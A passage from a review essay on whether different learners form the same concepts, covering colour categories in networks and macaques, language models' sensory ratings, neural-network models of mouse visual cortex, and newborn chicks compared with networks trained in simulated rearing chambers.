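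About seven colour borders mostly stayed in place as the bands moved. The pattern overlapped by 74% with the pattern from a network trained directly on seven colour categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved with the bands. A separate search for the borders that made colours easiest to learn found nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise. Ten people who did a similar matching task also had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green.

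The objective mattered. When De Vries and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same images to distinguish natural scenes from artificial ones, some of the network's colour borders also stayed in place, but they did not divide the spectrum in a human-like way. The architecture and the colours in the images are therefore not enough to produce the human-like pattern, although the researchers found that the distribution of colours in ImageNet may explain part of it.

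This experiment includes more human input than the naming games. People took the photographs and chose the object labels, and the three channels of a digital image (red, green and blue) suit an eye with three types of receptor. The main test also used hues along the edges of the cube formed by these channels. A different channel starts to change at each of the six corners on this path, which might create category borders. A smooth circle of hues through the cube still gave a categorical result, though a noisier one. Replacing the channels, for example by adding ultraviolet while keeping the objects the same, would test the sensor more directly, but nobody has done this yet.

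### Macaques with nearly human colour vision

Macaque monkeys provide the opposite comparison, because they have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. If shared colour categories come directly from the visual system, macaques should have them. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four macaques over 209,456 trials. In each trial, a monkey saw one of 64 colours and, after a brief delay, chose from four colours. It received a reward only for choosing the exact match.

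A monkey with a colour category centred on teal should tend to misremember nearby colours as closer to teal than they were. Errors from all four monkeys did cluster around two colours, teal and peach.

But an uneven colour space could produce the same clusters. The researchers had spaced their colours evenly in CIELUV, a standard space meant to match perception. If several of its teals look almost the same to a monkey, the monkey will often confuse them even without a category. With a category, the monkey should mistake a colour farther from the category's centre for its neighbour closer in more often than the reverse, whereas crowding should make both mistakes equally common.

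Garside and colleagues fitted a model of each explanation, along with a simpler model that had neither effect. The scores below penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and they can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Neither effect | Categories | Uneven colour space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four macaques | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| The macaque with a bias towards pea green | 97,181 | 96,352 | 95,242 |
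| Human adults in an earlier experiment | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |

The uneven colour space explained the monkeys' shared biases better than categories did, but the human data fitted categories better. Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques have no consensus colour categories and that people probably need language or some other cognitive mechanism to form them. The monkeys' choices still reflected how similar the colours were, since they confused similar colours more often than dissimilar ones.

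One monkey also had an asymmetric bias towards pea green, which the researchers interpret as a private category. This matters to their argument because it suggests the test would have detected shared categories if there had been any. However, the uneven-space model fitted this monkey's data best overall. The monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, although the researchers showed it colours only in the intact half of its visual field.

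The human comparison is also imperfect. People in the earlier experiment chose from a continuous ring of colours and got no reward for exact matches. Garside and colleagues ran the four-choice version online and found a similar human pattern, but had too little data per person to analyse individuals. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that the human categories in this paradigm do not match those in the World Color Survey, and that earlier studies reported stable colour borders in several species, including pigeons and goldfish.

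If the macaque result holds, it fits the simulations of Steels and Belpaeme, in which individuals with identical eyes formed different categories until inheritance or conversation coordinated them. It fits less well with de Vries and colleagues' network, since macaques recognise objects too. The results may differ because the network learned 1,000 object categories chosen by people, many of which a monkey has no reason to distinguish. Or the tests may measure different things, since the network had to extend a few training colours to the rest of the spectrum, while the monkeys had to remember exact shades. Giving the network the monkeys' task, or the monkeys the network's, would help separate these explanations.

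Similar eyes therefore seem to give monkeys and people a similar order of colours, but not the same borders. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept this, because the borders may be conventions on a continuum. Harnad (2005) argues in *Language and the game of life* that colour categories are unrepresentative of categories in general. Trees give learners much more to agree on than colours do, because each part of a tree helps predict the others.

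### Language models and concepts from the missing senses

Harnad also argues that language evolved because it lets people acquire categories through instruction instead of trial and error. A language model trained only on text acquires all its categories this way, so researchers can use it to study which parts of a concept can be learned without sight, taste or touch. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, discuss a study by Xu's group that takes this approach. They see language models as a way to separate what people learn about a concept by seeing or grasping things from what they learn through words.

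Researchers usually compare people with language models by asking both to rate how strongly a word relates to a sense or a part of the body, for instance on a scale from 0 to 5. They give the model nearly the same instructions as people and measure how well the two sets of ratings correlate. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, language models have reproduced many kinds of human ratings of words, but the study by Xu's group suggests that they may struggle to judge how strongly isolated words relate to the senses and to movement. We would expect this difficulty if some of the content of these concepts comes from having a body.

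A model that gives poor ratings may still contain the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes work by Wu's group in which fine-tuning a language model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance. Fine-tuning may have added new information about the senses, or only trained the model to express what its representations already contained. A linear probe on the original model would help distinguish these possibilities if the researchers tested it on kinds of words left out of the probe's training data.

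*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains what researchers can learn by comparing a text-only model with one that also has a sense. If the models' representations do not measurably differ, there is little reason to think the sense matters for the concepts in question. If they do differ, the models cannot be equally good models of the human mind, and new data from people should show which is better. But researchers could attribute the difference to the sense only if the models were otherwise matched, because the captions that come with pictures could improve a model's ratings even if the pictures contributed nothing.

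Text can also preserve much sensory structure. Huh and colleagues found that language models arranged colour words much as human perception arranges colours. People call limes green and lemons yellow because of their own receptors, and their word choices preserve some of the resulting similarities. A network trained on text therefore still learns from data shaped by human vision, even though it has no camera.

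*Language writ large* suggests that some of language models' apparent understanding could come from constraints inherent in language at a large scale. A model's success with text alone cannot show whether these constraints come from the world or from the people who talk about it. Its failures are also ambiguous, because the model may lack information that a different collection of text could supply. For example, people may seldom write down what every reader already knows from having hands.

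Researchers could test how writers' colour vision affects language models by training two matched models, one on descriptions by people with ordinary colour vision and the other on descriptions of the same scenes by people with red-green colour blindness. Any difference in how the models arranged colours would probably come from the writers' eyes. A shared arrangement might still come from human vision, because colour-blind people learn many colour names from people with ordinary colour vision.

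## Networks as models of mouse and primate vision

Macaques see almost as people do, so comparing the two reveals little about how a very different eye would affect a learner. Mice differ more from us. In *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021) note that mice have no fovea (the central patch of the retina that gives people sharp vision), have mostly dim-light receptors, and see less sharply than a person with 20/1000 vision. Mice can't tell researchers how they sort pictures, but researchers can record from a mouse's visual cortex and look for the network that best predicts the recordings. If different networks best predict mouse and monkey cortex, the differences between those networks may indicate what each species contributes to its own vision.

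### Predicting neurons with a network

Researchers score networks against animal recordings much as they do against human brain scans, except that the linear formula usually predicts the responses of single neurons rather than those of voxels. A network's neural predictivity is the score of its best layer on pictures not used to fit the formula.

Most of the mouse studies use recordings from the Allen Institute, whose researchers showed mice 118 photographs of natural scenes 50 times each. They recorded from six areas of visual cortex, including the primary area, V1. They made some recordings with calcium imaging, which detects a glow from active neurons, and others with Neuropixels, thin probes that pick up electrical spikes directly.

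The linear fit can give a poor model a high score. A layer may have thousands of entries, and a formula with more weights than pictures can reproduce any set of responses, even random ones. Testing on new pictures exposes this problem, but a network can still score well when most of its representation is irrelevant to the neuron. For example, if one entry in 1,000 follows the edges to which a neuron responds, the formula can rely on that entry and ignore the rest. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this because it compares distances without fitting anything, but, like CKA, it gives a lower score to a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions.

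Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model would not score 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score that this variability allows. To estimate it, researchers split the presentations into two halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the two averages. If this correlation is $\rho$, a perfect model would correlate with either average at about $\sqrt{\rho}$, so they divide the model's raw score $r$ by that amount:

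$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

For example, if the halves correlate at 0.64, a perfect model would score 0.8, and a model with a raw score of 0.4 is halfway to the ceiling.

Another possible ceiling is how well the neurons of other mice predict those of a given mouse. This is a fairer target for a model of mice in general, but it is much lower. In Conwell and colleagues' study, the other mice scored only about 0.27. The best networks scored 0.10 below that, more than a third short, and about 0.73 below the split-half correlation.

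### Why mouse cortex was a puzzle

In 2021, Storrs and colleagues described networks trained to name objects as unsurpassed at predicting how high-level visual areas in people and other primates represent natural images.

The result was different in mouse cortex. In *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?*, Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a convolutional network trained on ImageNet to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in four visual areas. It did better than classical models of visual neurons, but the same network with random weights did just as well, so training on object recognition apparently did not improve the predictions.

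Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, compared all six mouse areas with the layers of VGG16, a 16-layer network that names objects. In primates, successive areas tend to match successive layers. The mouse areas all matched the middle layers best. V1 matched slightly earlier layers than the other areas, which had no clear order. Two areas matched VGG16 poorly at every layer, so the researchers suggested that these areas do something that requires different features from naming objects.

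### Resolution, objective and depth

Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, asked whether the problem was the choice of network. They varied the image resolution, the objective and the architecture, especially its depth. Their most successful objective was contrastive, with cropped, recoloured or flipped copies of one photograph as the items that belong together. All the trained networks below learned from ImageNet, and the scores are corrected for noise.

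| Network | Image width in pixels | Objective | Score on Neuropixels | Score on calcium imaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 224 | Naming objects | 26.0% | 20.4% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Naming objects | 33.2% | 27.1% |
| VGG16 | 64 | Contrastive | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | 64 | Naming objects | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | 64 | Contrastive | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Four-layer network | 64 | None (untrained) | 32.8% | 28.7% |
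| Four-layer network | 64 | Contrastive | 38.0% | 30.9% |

The contrastive AlexNet was the best model, and its first four layers matched the cortex most closely. On the Neuropixels data, it reached about 90% of the score that other mice achieved, compared with 56% for VGG16 at full resolution. The lower resolution accounts for about 7 of the 15 points between these two networks, the contrastive objective for 4 to 5, and the shallower architecture for the remaining 3 to 4.

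The result for resolution agrees with the known acuity of the mouse eye. A mouse can make out at most half a cycle of a striped pattern per degree of its visual field. Each cycle takes at least two pixels to display, so one pixel per degree is enough. V1 covers roughly 60 to 90 degrees, so an image for a mouse needs to be only about 60 to 90 pixels wide. Lowering the resolution too far made the match worse again.

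Adding the contrastive objective's photograph alterations to training on object names did not help, so the alterations alone do not explain the objective's benefit. Networks trained on older self-supervised objectives, such as predicting a picture's rotation, generally matched mouse cortex no better than those trained on object names. A network's accuracy at naming objects also did not predict how well it matched mouse cortex. A linear classifier on the contrastive AlexNet named only 16% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the full-resolution VGG16, the worst match in the table, named 72%.

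The case for a shallow network is weaker. Contrastive networks from the ResNet family, with 18 to 152 layers, scored 39.0% to 39.9% on the Neuropixels data, with no steady trend as depth increased. Modelling mouse cortex therefore does not seem to require a deep network, but depth does little harm. Copying the animal's anatomy did not help either. MouseNet, an existing convolutional network based on the connections in the mouse brain, scored 36.0% with the contrastive objective.

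The untrained four-layer network did better than the fully trained VGG16 did at full resolution. A convolutional network can evidently predict a fair amount of mouse cortex without training, as long as its input is about as coarse as a mouse's.

### A simulated rodent in a maze

Nayebi and colleagues suggest that a contrastive objective produces general-purpose vision, even though the objective itself, unlike recognising predators, has no obvious use for an animal. To test this, they used their networks as the visual system of a simulated rodent with a realistic body, which moved through a maze collecting blue orbs. They kept the visual network fixed and trained only the part that chose movements.

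The rodent earned an average reward of 297 with the contrastive network trained on ImageNet and 262 with the network trained to name objects. Networks trained on the maze itself earned more. One trained directly to earn rewards reached 462, and a contrastive network trained on views of the maze reached 412. But the contrastive network did better than the reward-trained one on new tasks, such as recognising textures and judging the position and size of objects, and it also predicted mouse neurons better.

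These results support the idea that mouse vision resembles a general system more than one specialised for a single task. They don't show that generality is why mouse vision developed as it did. Each result comes from only two training runs, and the reported margins of error, about 6 points of reward, include variation between episodes.

For both kinds of objective, networks trained on ImageNet photographs, taken by people, matched mouse cortex better than networks trained on a simulated rodent's view of the maze. Nayebi and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic images in the maze.

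### Two pathways from predicting video

In mammals, the ventral visual pathway mainly supports recognition and the dorsal pathway mainly supports movement, although the division is less clear in mice than in primates. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, asked whether a single objective could produce both pathways. They trained networks to predict their own later representations of a video from earlier ones, then compared the networks with calcium recordings from mice watching films.

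A network with one pathway matched the ventral areas well, but it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did. The researchers then split the network after its first layer into two identical pathways, each half as wide as the original. After training, one pathway resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The match with the most dorsal area improved greatly, while the match with two of the three ventral areas got slightly worse.

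Bakhtiari and colleagues had suspected that the two kinds of representation compete, because recognising a shape requires a network to ignore its movement, and vice versa. Separate pathways let the network do both. The researchers built in two pathways but didn't assign a role to either. Networks trained to label actions in videos matched only the ventral areas, so the objective mattered as well as the architecture.

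In Bakhtiari and colleagues' study, a network trained to name objects matched the two most ventral areas better than an untrained network did, contrary to Cadena and colleagues' result. It matched the most dorsal area worse than the untrained network did. They suggest that films may reveal differences that still photographs don't, because films make neurons respond more strongly.

### What surveys of many networks found

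Conwell and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of 91 architectures with 6,619 reliable neurons from the calcium recordings. When they predicted single neurons, 17 of the untrained networks matched or beat their trained versions, including VGG16, as Cadena and colleagues had found. But training improved every architecture's score on representational similarity analysis (RSA), so the flexible fit used to predict single neurons may partly explain why untrained networks did so well. Training helped transformers and other networks without convolution the most, which suggests that untrained networks scored well because of convolution.

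The survey also included one architecture trained separately on 24 visual tasks. The networks that best matched single neurons were trained on tasks that depend on simple two-dimensional image features, such as filling in missing parts. On RSA, the top three tasks were dividing a picture into regions, naming objects, and labelling each region. All three had ranked among the top five in an earlier study of which visual skills help a simulated agent navigate. Conwell and colleagues suggest that mouse vision may be organised for navigation, which would fit the maze results. However, the high rank of object naming makes it harder to argue that object categories are foreign to mice.

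Unlike Nayebi's group, Conwell's group found no clear advantage for self-supervised learning. On single neurons, their best self-supervised ResNet-50 scored 0.182 and the version trained on category names scored 0.184. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Conwell's group used only calcium recordings, and on the calcium data in Nayebi's study the contrastive ResNet-50 led by only 0.4 percentage points (31.1% to 30.7%). The main conclusion Nayebi's group drew about the objective therefore depends heavily on the Neuropixels recordings, which they consider more reliable.

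Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways*, compared 81 networks with mouse and macaque recordings. The twelve spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses over time as neurons do, usually scored somewhat higher than ordinary networks with nearly the same design. In mice, networks with more parameters matched the cortex less well (rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.65 on three measures), and depth made no significant difference. In Conwell and colleagues' survey, by contrast, deeper networks did slightly better (correlations of about 0.2), and size had a weak negative effect only on RSA.

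The number of parameters may not be the cause. Many of the networks that best matched the mouse process an image through several parallel branches, which also saves parameters. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that mouse cortex works in parallel too. Conwell and colleagues attribute the effect of size in their survey mostly to the VGG networks, which are large and did poorly.

### Newer recordings and the "Mouse vs. AI" competition

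In the NeurIPS 2025 competition "Mouse vs. AI", entrants built agents for a visual foraging task. One track scored robustness to visual changes, and another scored how well the agents' networks predicted activity in mouse neurons. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe their winning entries in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. Their best network for predicting neural activity had 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters, while simpler networks were more robust.

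This result may be consistent with the earlier preference for small, shallow networks, although it appears to contradict it. A network with 17.8 million parameters is still small by the standards of the earlier surveys, since VGG16 has about 138 million. The agents also had to act in a simulated environment, whereas most earlier networks only learned from photographs. The result suggests that the best depth for a model of mouse cortex depends on the task, and that the features that best predict mouse neurons are not always the most useful for robust foraging.

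Other researchers train networks directly on recorded neural activity. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) cites two Sensorium competitions for predicting large-scale activity in mouse visual cortex, the second from videos, and a "foundation model" that predicts responses to new types of stimuli. Such a network may predict neural activity very well, but because it was trained on neural responses, its success does not show which goals or images would lead a learner to see like a mouse. It could still stand in for the cortex in tests with far more than 118 pictures.

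### Eyes, brain size and way of life

Mice and macaques live in the same physical world, so if different networks match them best, the reason could be a difference between the animals. The three factors that Nayebi and colleagues varied suggest what that difference might be. Resolution corresponds to the eye, depth to the size and layout of the brain, and the objective to the animal's way of life.

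The evidence is strongest for the eye, because measurements of mouse eyesight predict roughly the resolution that worked. For the brain, Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks with fewer than 18 processing steps predict macaque cortex less well than those with at least 50. In mice, eight layers were enough. The argument about the mouse's way of life is the weakest, because no separate measurement shows what mouse vision is for. The researchers infer the goal from the same scores it is supposed to explain, with some support from the maze results.

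Even if different networks best model mouse and primate vision, the two species may also share categories. Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2021), in *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, taught mice to sort visual stimuli into categories, and the mice applied the categories to new examples. When the researchers inactivated the visual cortex, the mice performed worse. A mouse could therefore form a category that a monkey also has, even if the features in its cortex differ in strength from those in the monkey's.

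### Recordings, pictures and passive animals

The apparent difference between the species could also come from how researchers studied them, because comparisons between species usually change the recording method and the pictures as well as the animal. The recording method can affect results even within one species. Replacing the naming objective with the contrastive one raised AlexNet's score by 4.1 points on the Neuropixels data but only 1.3 on the calcium data, although the mice viewed the same photographs in both.

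Comparisons between mice and primates often change the brain area as well as the species. The mouse scores combine V1 with neighbouring areas, while the best-known primate results come from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, report that networks that name objects better also tend to predict this late area better in macaques, though the trend reverses among the most accurate networks. They report no such benefit in the early areas V1 and V2, and Nayebi and colleagues found none in mice. The best V2 model in the 2023 study was a network with only two stages, each trained with its own self-supervised objective. So a shallow, self-supervised network can be the better model for some macaque areas too, and some of the difference between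 mice and primates may be a difference between early and late vision.

The choice of pictures may matter as much. In Huang and colleagues' macaque data, deeper networks matched the cortex better when the monkeys viewed faces (correlations of 0.53 to 0.66). With computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds, deeper networks did worse on two of the three measures (−0.41 and −0.58). The recordings also came from partly different areas, so the pictures may not be the only cause. But if the effect of depth can reverse within one species, a difference between species in the best-matching network depth is weak evidence about their brains.

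Flat photographs may also suit people better than mice. According to *Moculus*, a paper on a virtual reality system for mice, the animals understand little of what flat projections show. Adding more natural three-dimensional elements made them engage with tasks and learn to tell things apart more than 200 times faster than on ordinary monitors. The Allen recordings could therefore underestimate what mouse cortex represents when a mouse explores a real scene.

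The Allen Institute recorded from awake mice, so anaesthesia cannot explain the mouse results. But these mice watched passively, without a task, and both Conwell's and Nayebi's groups excluded calcium-imaging neurons whose responses changed substantially when the mouse ran. Goltstein and colleagues found that learning categories changed how neurons in visual cortex responded, most of all in the postrhinal area, which the Allen recordings do not cover. A network trained to name objects might match a mouse trained to sort pictures better than it matches an untrained, passive one.

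To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show both species the same films at a resolution suited to each, record comparable areas by the same method while the animals perform similar tasks, and test the same networks on all the recordings. Neither Nayebi's nor Huang's group did this. For now, the difference in useful resolution seems to be a real effect of the eye, while the differences in network depth and training objective could shrink considerably under matched conditions.

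### What mice and primates share

Nayebi and colleagues report that contrastive networks predict primate cortex about as well as networks trained on object names do, so the same objective, which needs no human labels, can be used to model both mouse and primate vision. Conwell and colleagues argue that insights that hold for both animals are more likely to be fundamental to perception than quirks of one lineage, because tens of millions of years of evolution separate mice and primates.

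If a feature appears in both mouse and macaque cortex, we can rule out explanations that depend on sharp central vision or on hands that pick things up. But mice and macaques inherited their eyes and the basic plan of their visual cortex from a common mammalian ancestor. A grouping that this plan favours would appear in both species, whether or not it reflected the structure of the world. The two species are therefore more like two learners that share a bias than two independent learners. Adding an octopus would be more informative than adding another mammal, because its camera-like eyes and large brain evolved separately.

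The networks are not fully independent of mammals either, since the visual cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks. This could be one reason even untrained convolutional networks predict mouse neurons fairly well. Transformers lack this built-in resemblance, yet in Conwell and colleagues' survey, trained transformers predicted mouse cortex about as well as convolutional networks did at similar depths. The features transformers share with the mouse must therefore come mostly from training, though this still used photographs that people had taken and labelled.

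## Newborn chicks and networks raised in the same chambers

Researchers rarely know what an adult mouse or monkey saw growing up. If a network predicts the animal's neurons badly, the reason could be a difference in experience rather than in brains. Controlled rearing removes much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter raises an animal from birth and decides which objects it sees. A network can then learn from a simulation of the same surroundings. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has compared newborn chickens with networks in this way.

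### Why chicks suit the purpose

Newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons all need a parent, as Wood and Wood (2015) point out in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*. The newborn sees its parent from many angles, and could learn from this how an object's appearance changes as it turns. Even an hour in an altered visual world can change how a brain recognises objects.

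Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They hatch in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry them to their chambers in darkness too, so the first object a chick sees is one the researchers chose.

Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. A researcher can therefore test recognition without training or reward, by showing a chick two objects and measuring how much time it spends near each. After the critical period for imprinting ends, a chick can go through more than a hundred tests without much change to its memory of the first object.

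Chicks are more distantly related to humans than mice are, but common ancestry could still explain some agreement. Wood and Wood argue that birds and mammals process images with the same inherited circuits, although the circuits are arranged in clusters in birds and in layers in mammals.

### One object for a week

Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, raised 35 chicks, each alone in a white chamber with a monitor at either end. During the first week, one monitor at a time showed a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60° every six seconds. Each chick was raised in one of four conditions, which paired one of two objects with one of two viewpoint ranges. Wood fed the chicks loose grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape.

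In the second week, each chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One monitor showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. The chick's object turned through one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. Each range came up 14 times, for 168 trials per chick.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% for the familiar range and 69% for the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The task is hard because turning one of these objects can change the pixels more than replacing it with the other does, so a chick that compared raw images would often choose the wrong monitor.

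Wood and Wood later showed ten chicks an object in only three still images, 15° apart, which changed once a second. The chicks still chose correctly in 59% of trials across 27 ranges of view.

Wood concluded from the 2013 experiment that the newborn brain has built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle. This follows only if a week with one object is too little experience to learn the skill from, and we can't reliably judge that by intuition.

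### Building a digital twin

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, put the question to networks. Their method relies on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rearing chamber:

1. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, with the same proportions and the same object on its monitors.
2. They sent a virtual agent with a camera on its head through the chamber. It walked to a random spot while looking at the object, turned its head 30° in each direction about three axes, and then walked to another spot.
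3. They recorded 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each of the four rearing conditions.
4. They trained 18-layer convolutional networks from random weights on the images from one condition, using one of five self-supervised algorithms.
5. They froze the weights and gave the networks new images of both objects in all 12 ranges.
6. They trained a linear probe to identify the object in 11 of the ranges and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until every range had been the test.

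Two of the algorithms were autoencoders. The other three (SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins) learn to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image.

All five algorithms did better than chance, with averages ranging from 68.5% for one of the autoencoders to 82.6% for SimCLR. Pandey and colleagues also tested GreedyInfoMax, which trains each block of layers separately. Ordinary training sends error signals back through the whole network, which brains probably don't do. GreedyInfoMax also learned the task, so the result does not depend on those signals.

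These percentages are not directly comparable with the chicks'. A network's score is the share of images that the probe labels correctly, while a chick's score is the share of trials in which it stayed closer to its own object. A chick might recognise its object and still move away from it.

### How wiring and learning trade off

Untrained networks already did fairly well, much as they did at predicting mouse cortex. Untrained networks with 10 layers scored 60.1%, and those with 34 layers scored 76.1%. Pandey and colleagues regard convolution as built-in knowledge of how images are laid out, so in their view more layers provide more of it.

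The gain from learning, by contrast, shrank with depth. Training with SimCLR raised the 10-layer network's score by 28.8 percentage points to 88.9%, the best of any network, but raised the 34-layer network's score by only 4.2 points, to about 80%. The pattern held across training sets of 5,000 to 80,000 images, which suggests that the larger networks weren't simply short of data. A ceiling on the scores cannot explain it either, since the 34-layer network finished well below the 10-layer one.

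The best network's accuracy rose with the number of images until about 20,000 and then levelled off. An autoencoder did not improve with more images. The chamber therefore contained enough information to learn from, but how much a network learned depended heavily on its objective.

With a labelled probe, the untrained 34-layer network scores higher than the chicks, although it has never received an image of either object. This makes it harder to conclude that chicks learn this skill. The gain over the untrained baseline is therefore better evidence of learning than the score itself.

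### Learning from the order of the images

The first networks treated each image separately, but a real chick sees one view turn into the next. Earlier experiments had found that chicks learn to recognise objects properly only if the objects move slowly and smoothly. In their third experiment, Pandey and colleagues therefore replaced SimCLR's altered copies with neighbouring frames. The network learned to give similar vectors to images that came within three frames of each other, or about 300 milliseconds, and different vectors to the rest. For an image with vector $z_t$, the loss is

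$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_t, z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(z_t, z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{\text{sim}(z_t, z_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the similarity of two vectors, $\tau$ is a fixed setting, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose there are ten others, with a similarity of 0.9 for the next two frames and 0.1 for the remaining eight. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is 0.59. If all ten similarities were equal, it would be 1.61.

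This objective rewards the network for tracking how views change over time. It never requires the network to distinguish two objects, since the chamber contains only one. Yet training raised a small four-layer network's score from 52.5% to 77.2%. This is clearer evidence of learning than the deeper networks provide, because the small network's wiring contributed almost nothing.

### Removing the convolutional bias

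Even a small convolutional network has some spatial bias built in. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already tested transformers, which have less. Their networks divided each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches and had to learn how the patches related to one another. Each patch still grouped neighbouring pixels, so a little of the bias remained.

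With the time-based objective and 80,000 images from the chamber, transformers of all four sizes did at least as well as the chicks, despite transformers' reputation for needing enormous amounts of data. The smallest scored lower than the rest, and the larger ones needed no more images than the medium-sized ones. A transformer that learned instead by reconstructing video with 90% of its patches hidden also matched the chicks. A convolutional network with the time-based objective outperformed the time-based transformers by 7.3% and the video-reconstructing one by 19.6%, perhaps because of its wiring. In the 2024 study, untrained transformers of every size scored about the same, whereas untrained convolutional networks had improved with depth.

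So convolution helps networks recognise objects from new angles but is not necessary. This is useful evidence in a robustness analysis because it rules out the explanation that networks can do this only because engineers built convolution into them.

### The same skill from a different world

The last experiment in the 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues varied the training environment rather than the learner. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras that graduate students wore on their heads during ordinary days, then gave them the chick test. Of the 11 networks, seven did better after training on the students' video, two did better after chamber training, and two showed no clear difference. Overall, the two kinds of training led to similar scores.

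The researchers take this to suggest that a learner can learn nearly as much from one object in a white room as from a whole city, provided it sees the object from enough positions. This fits the idea of world structure, because in both worlds solid things change their appearance in an orderly way as the viewer moves.

The result also shows that the probe tests only whether a network's vectors distinguish two objects across changes of view. Networks trained on the students' video had never seen either test object, so they could not have recognised one as familiar. A chick has to distinguish the objects and also remember which one it grew up with.

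### When networks group by shape and when by colour

In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) asked which features networks use to group unfamiliar objects. They based the simulated chamber on another chick experiment, in which the single object had two faces that differed in shape and colour.

The test used 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. The shape score is the average similarity between the vectors of objects that share a shape, and the colour score is the average for objects that share a colour. Transformers grouped the objects almost entirely by colour before training, but after training in the chamber, all but the smallest size grouped them by shape.

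The researchers then changed the agent's experience but kept the chamber and the object the same. In one condition, the agent stared at the object instead of turning its head. In others, it jumped between positions instead of walking, sometimes only along a line towards the object or only along a line across the room. In the last condition, the researchers shuffled the order of the images. The table gives shape scores first and colour scores second, for a six-layer transformer and a convolutional network with the same objective.

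| Experience | Transformer | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Full exploration | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Jumps instead of walking | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Jumps towards and away from the object only | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Jumps from side to side only | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
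| Shuffled images | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

With restricted movement, the transformer stopped grouping by colour but did not start grouping by shape. The convolutional network needed much less variety, so its architecture again substituted for experience. Shuffling prevented both networks from learning to group by shape, which is unsurprising because the objective then pulled together unrelated images.

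Each transformer score is an average over only three training runs, and chance affected the results. A three-layer transformer learned to group by shape even when the agent jumped only from side to side. When the researchers trained ten more copies in that condition, four grouped by shape, compared with nine out of ten with full exploration.

### A simulated retina

The change from colour to shape depended on altered training images as well as on movement. Some images were turned grey and others had their colours randomly changed, which trains a network to ignore colour. Pandey and colleagues tested each alteration separately, using video from people's head cameras. Without any alterations, transformers of every size still grouped by colour after training, with shape scores of at most 0.05. Blurring, cropping and flipping made no real difference, while greying the images or changing their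 colours made the networks group by shape.

People don't receive randomly recoloured images, but about 95% of the light receptors in a human eye are rods, which do not detect colour. The cones, which do, are most concentrated at the centre of the retina. The researchers therefore replaced all the alterations with a simple artificial retina that kept colour inside a central disc and turned the rest of each image grey. They varied only the radius of the disc, in images 320 pixels wide. These are the results for the six-layer transformer, tested on full-colour images:

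| Radius of colour disc in pixels | Share of image in colour | Shape score | Colour score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 7.5 | 0.2% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.7% | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.8% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 11% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 120 | 44% | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The world, objective and architecture were the same in every row, so the sensor alone determined whether shape or colour dominated. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, this is a clear case of learner structure, because the scenes contain both regularities and the sensor affects which one the learner uses to group things.

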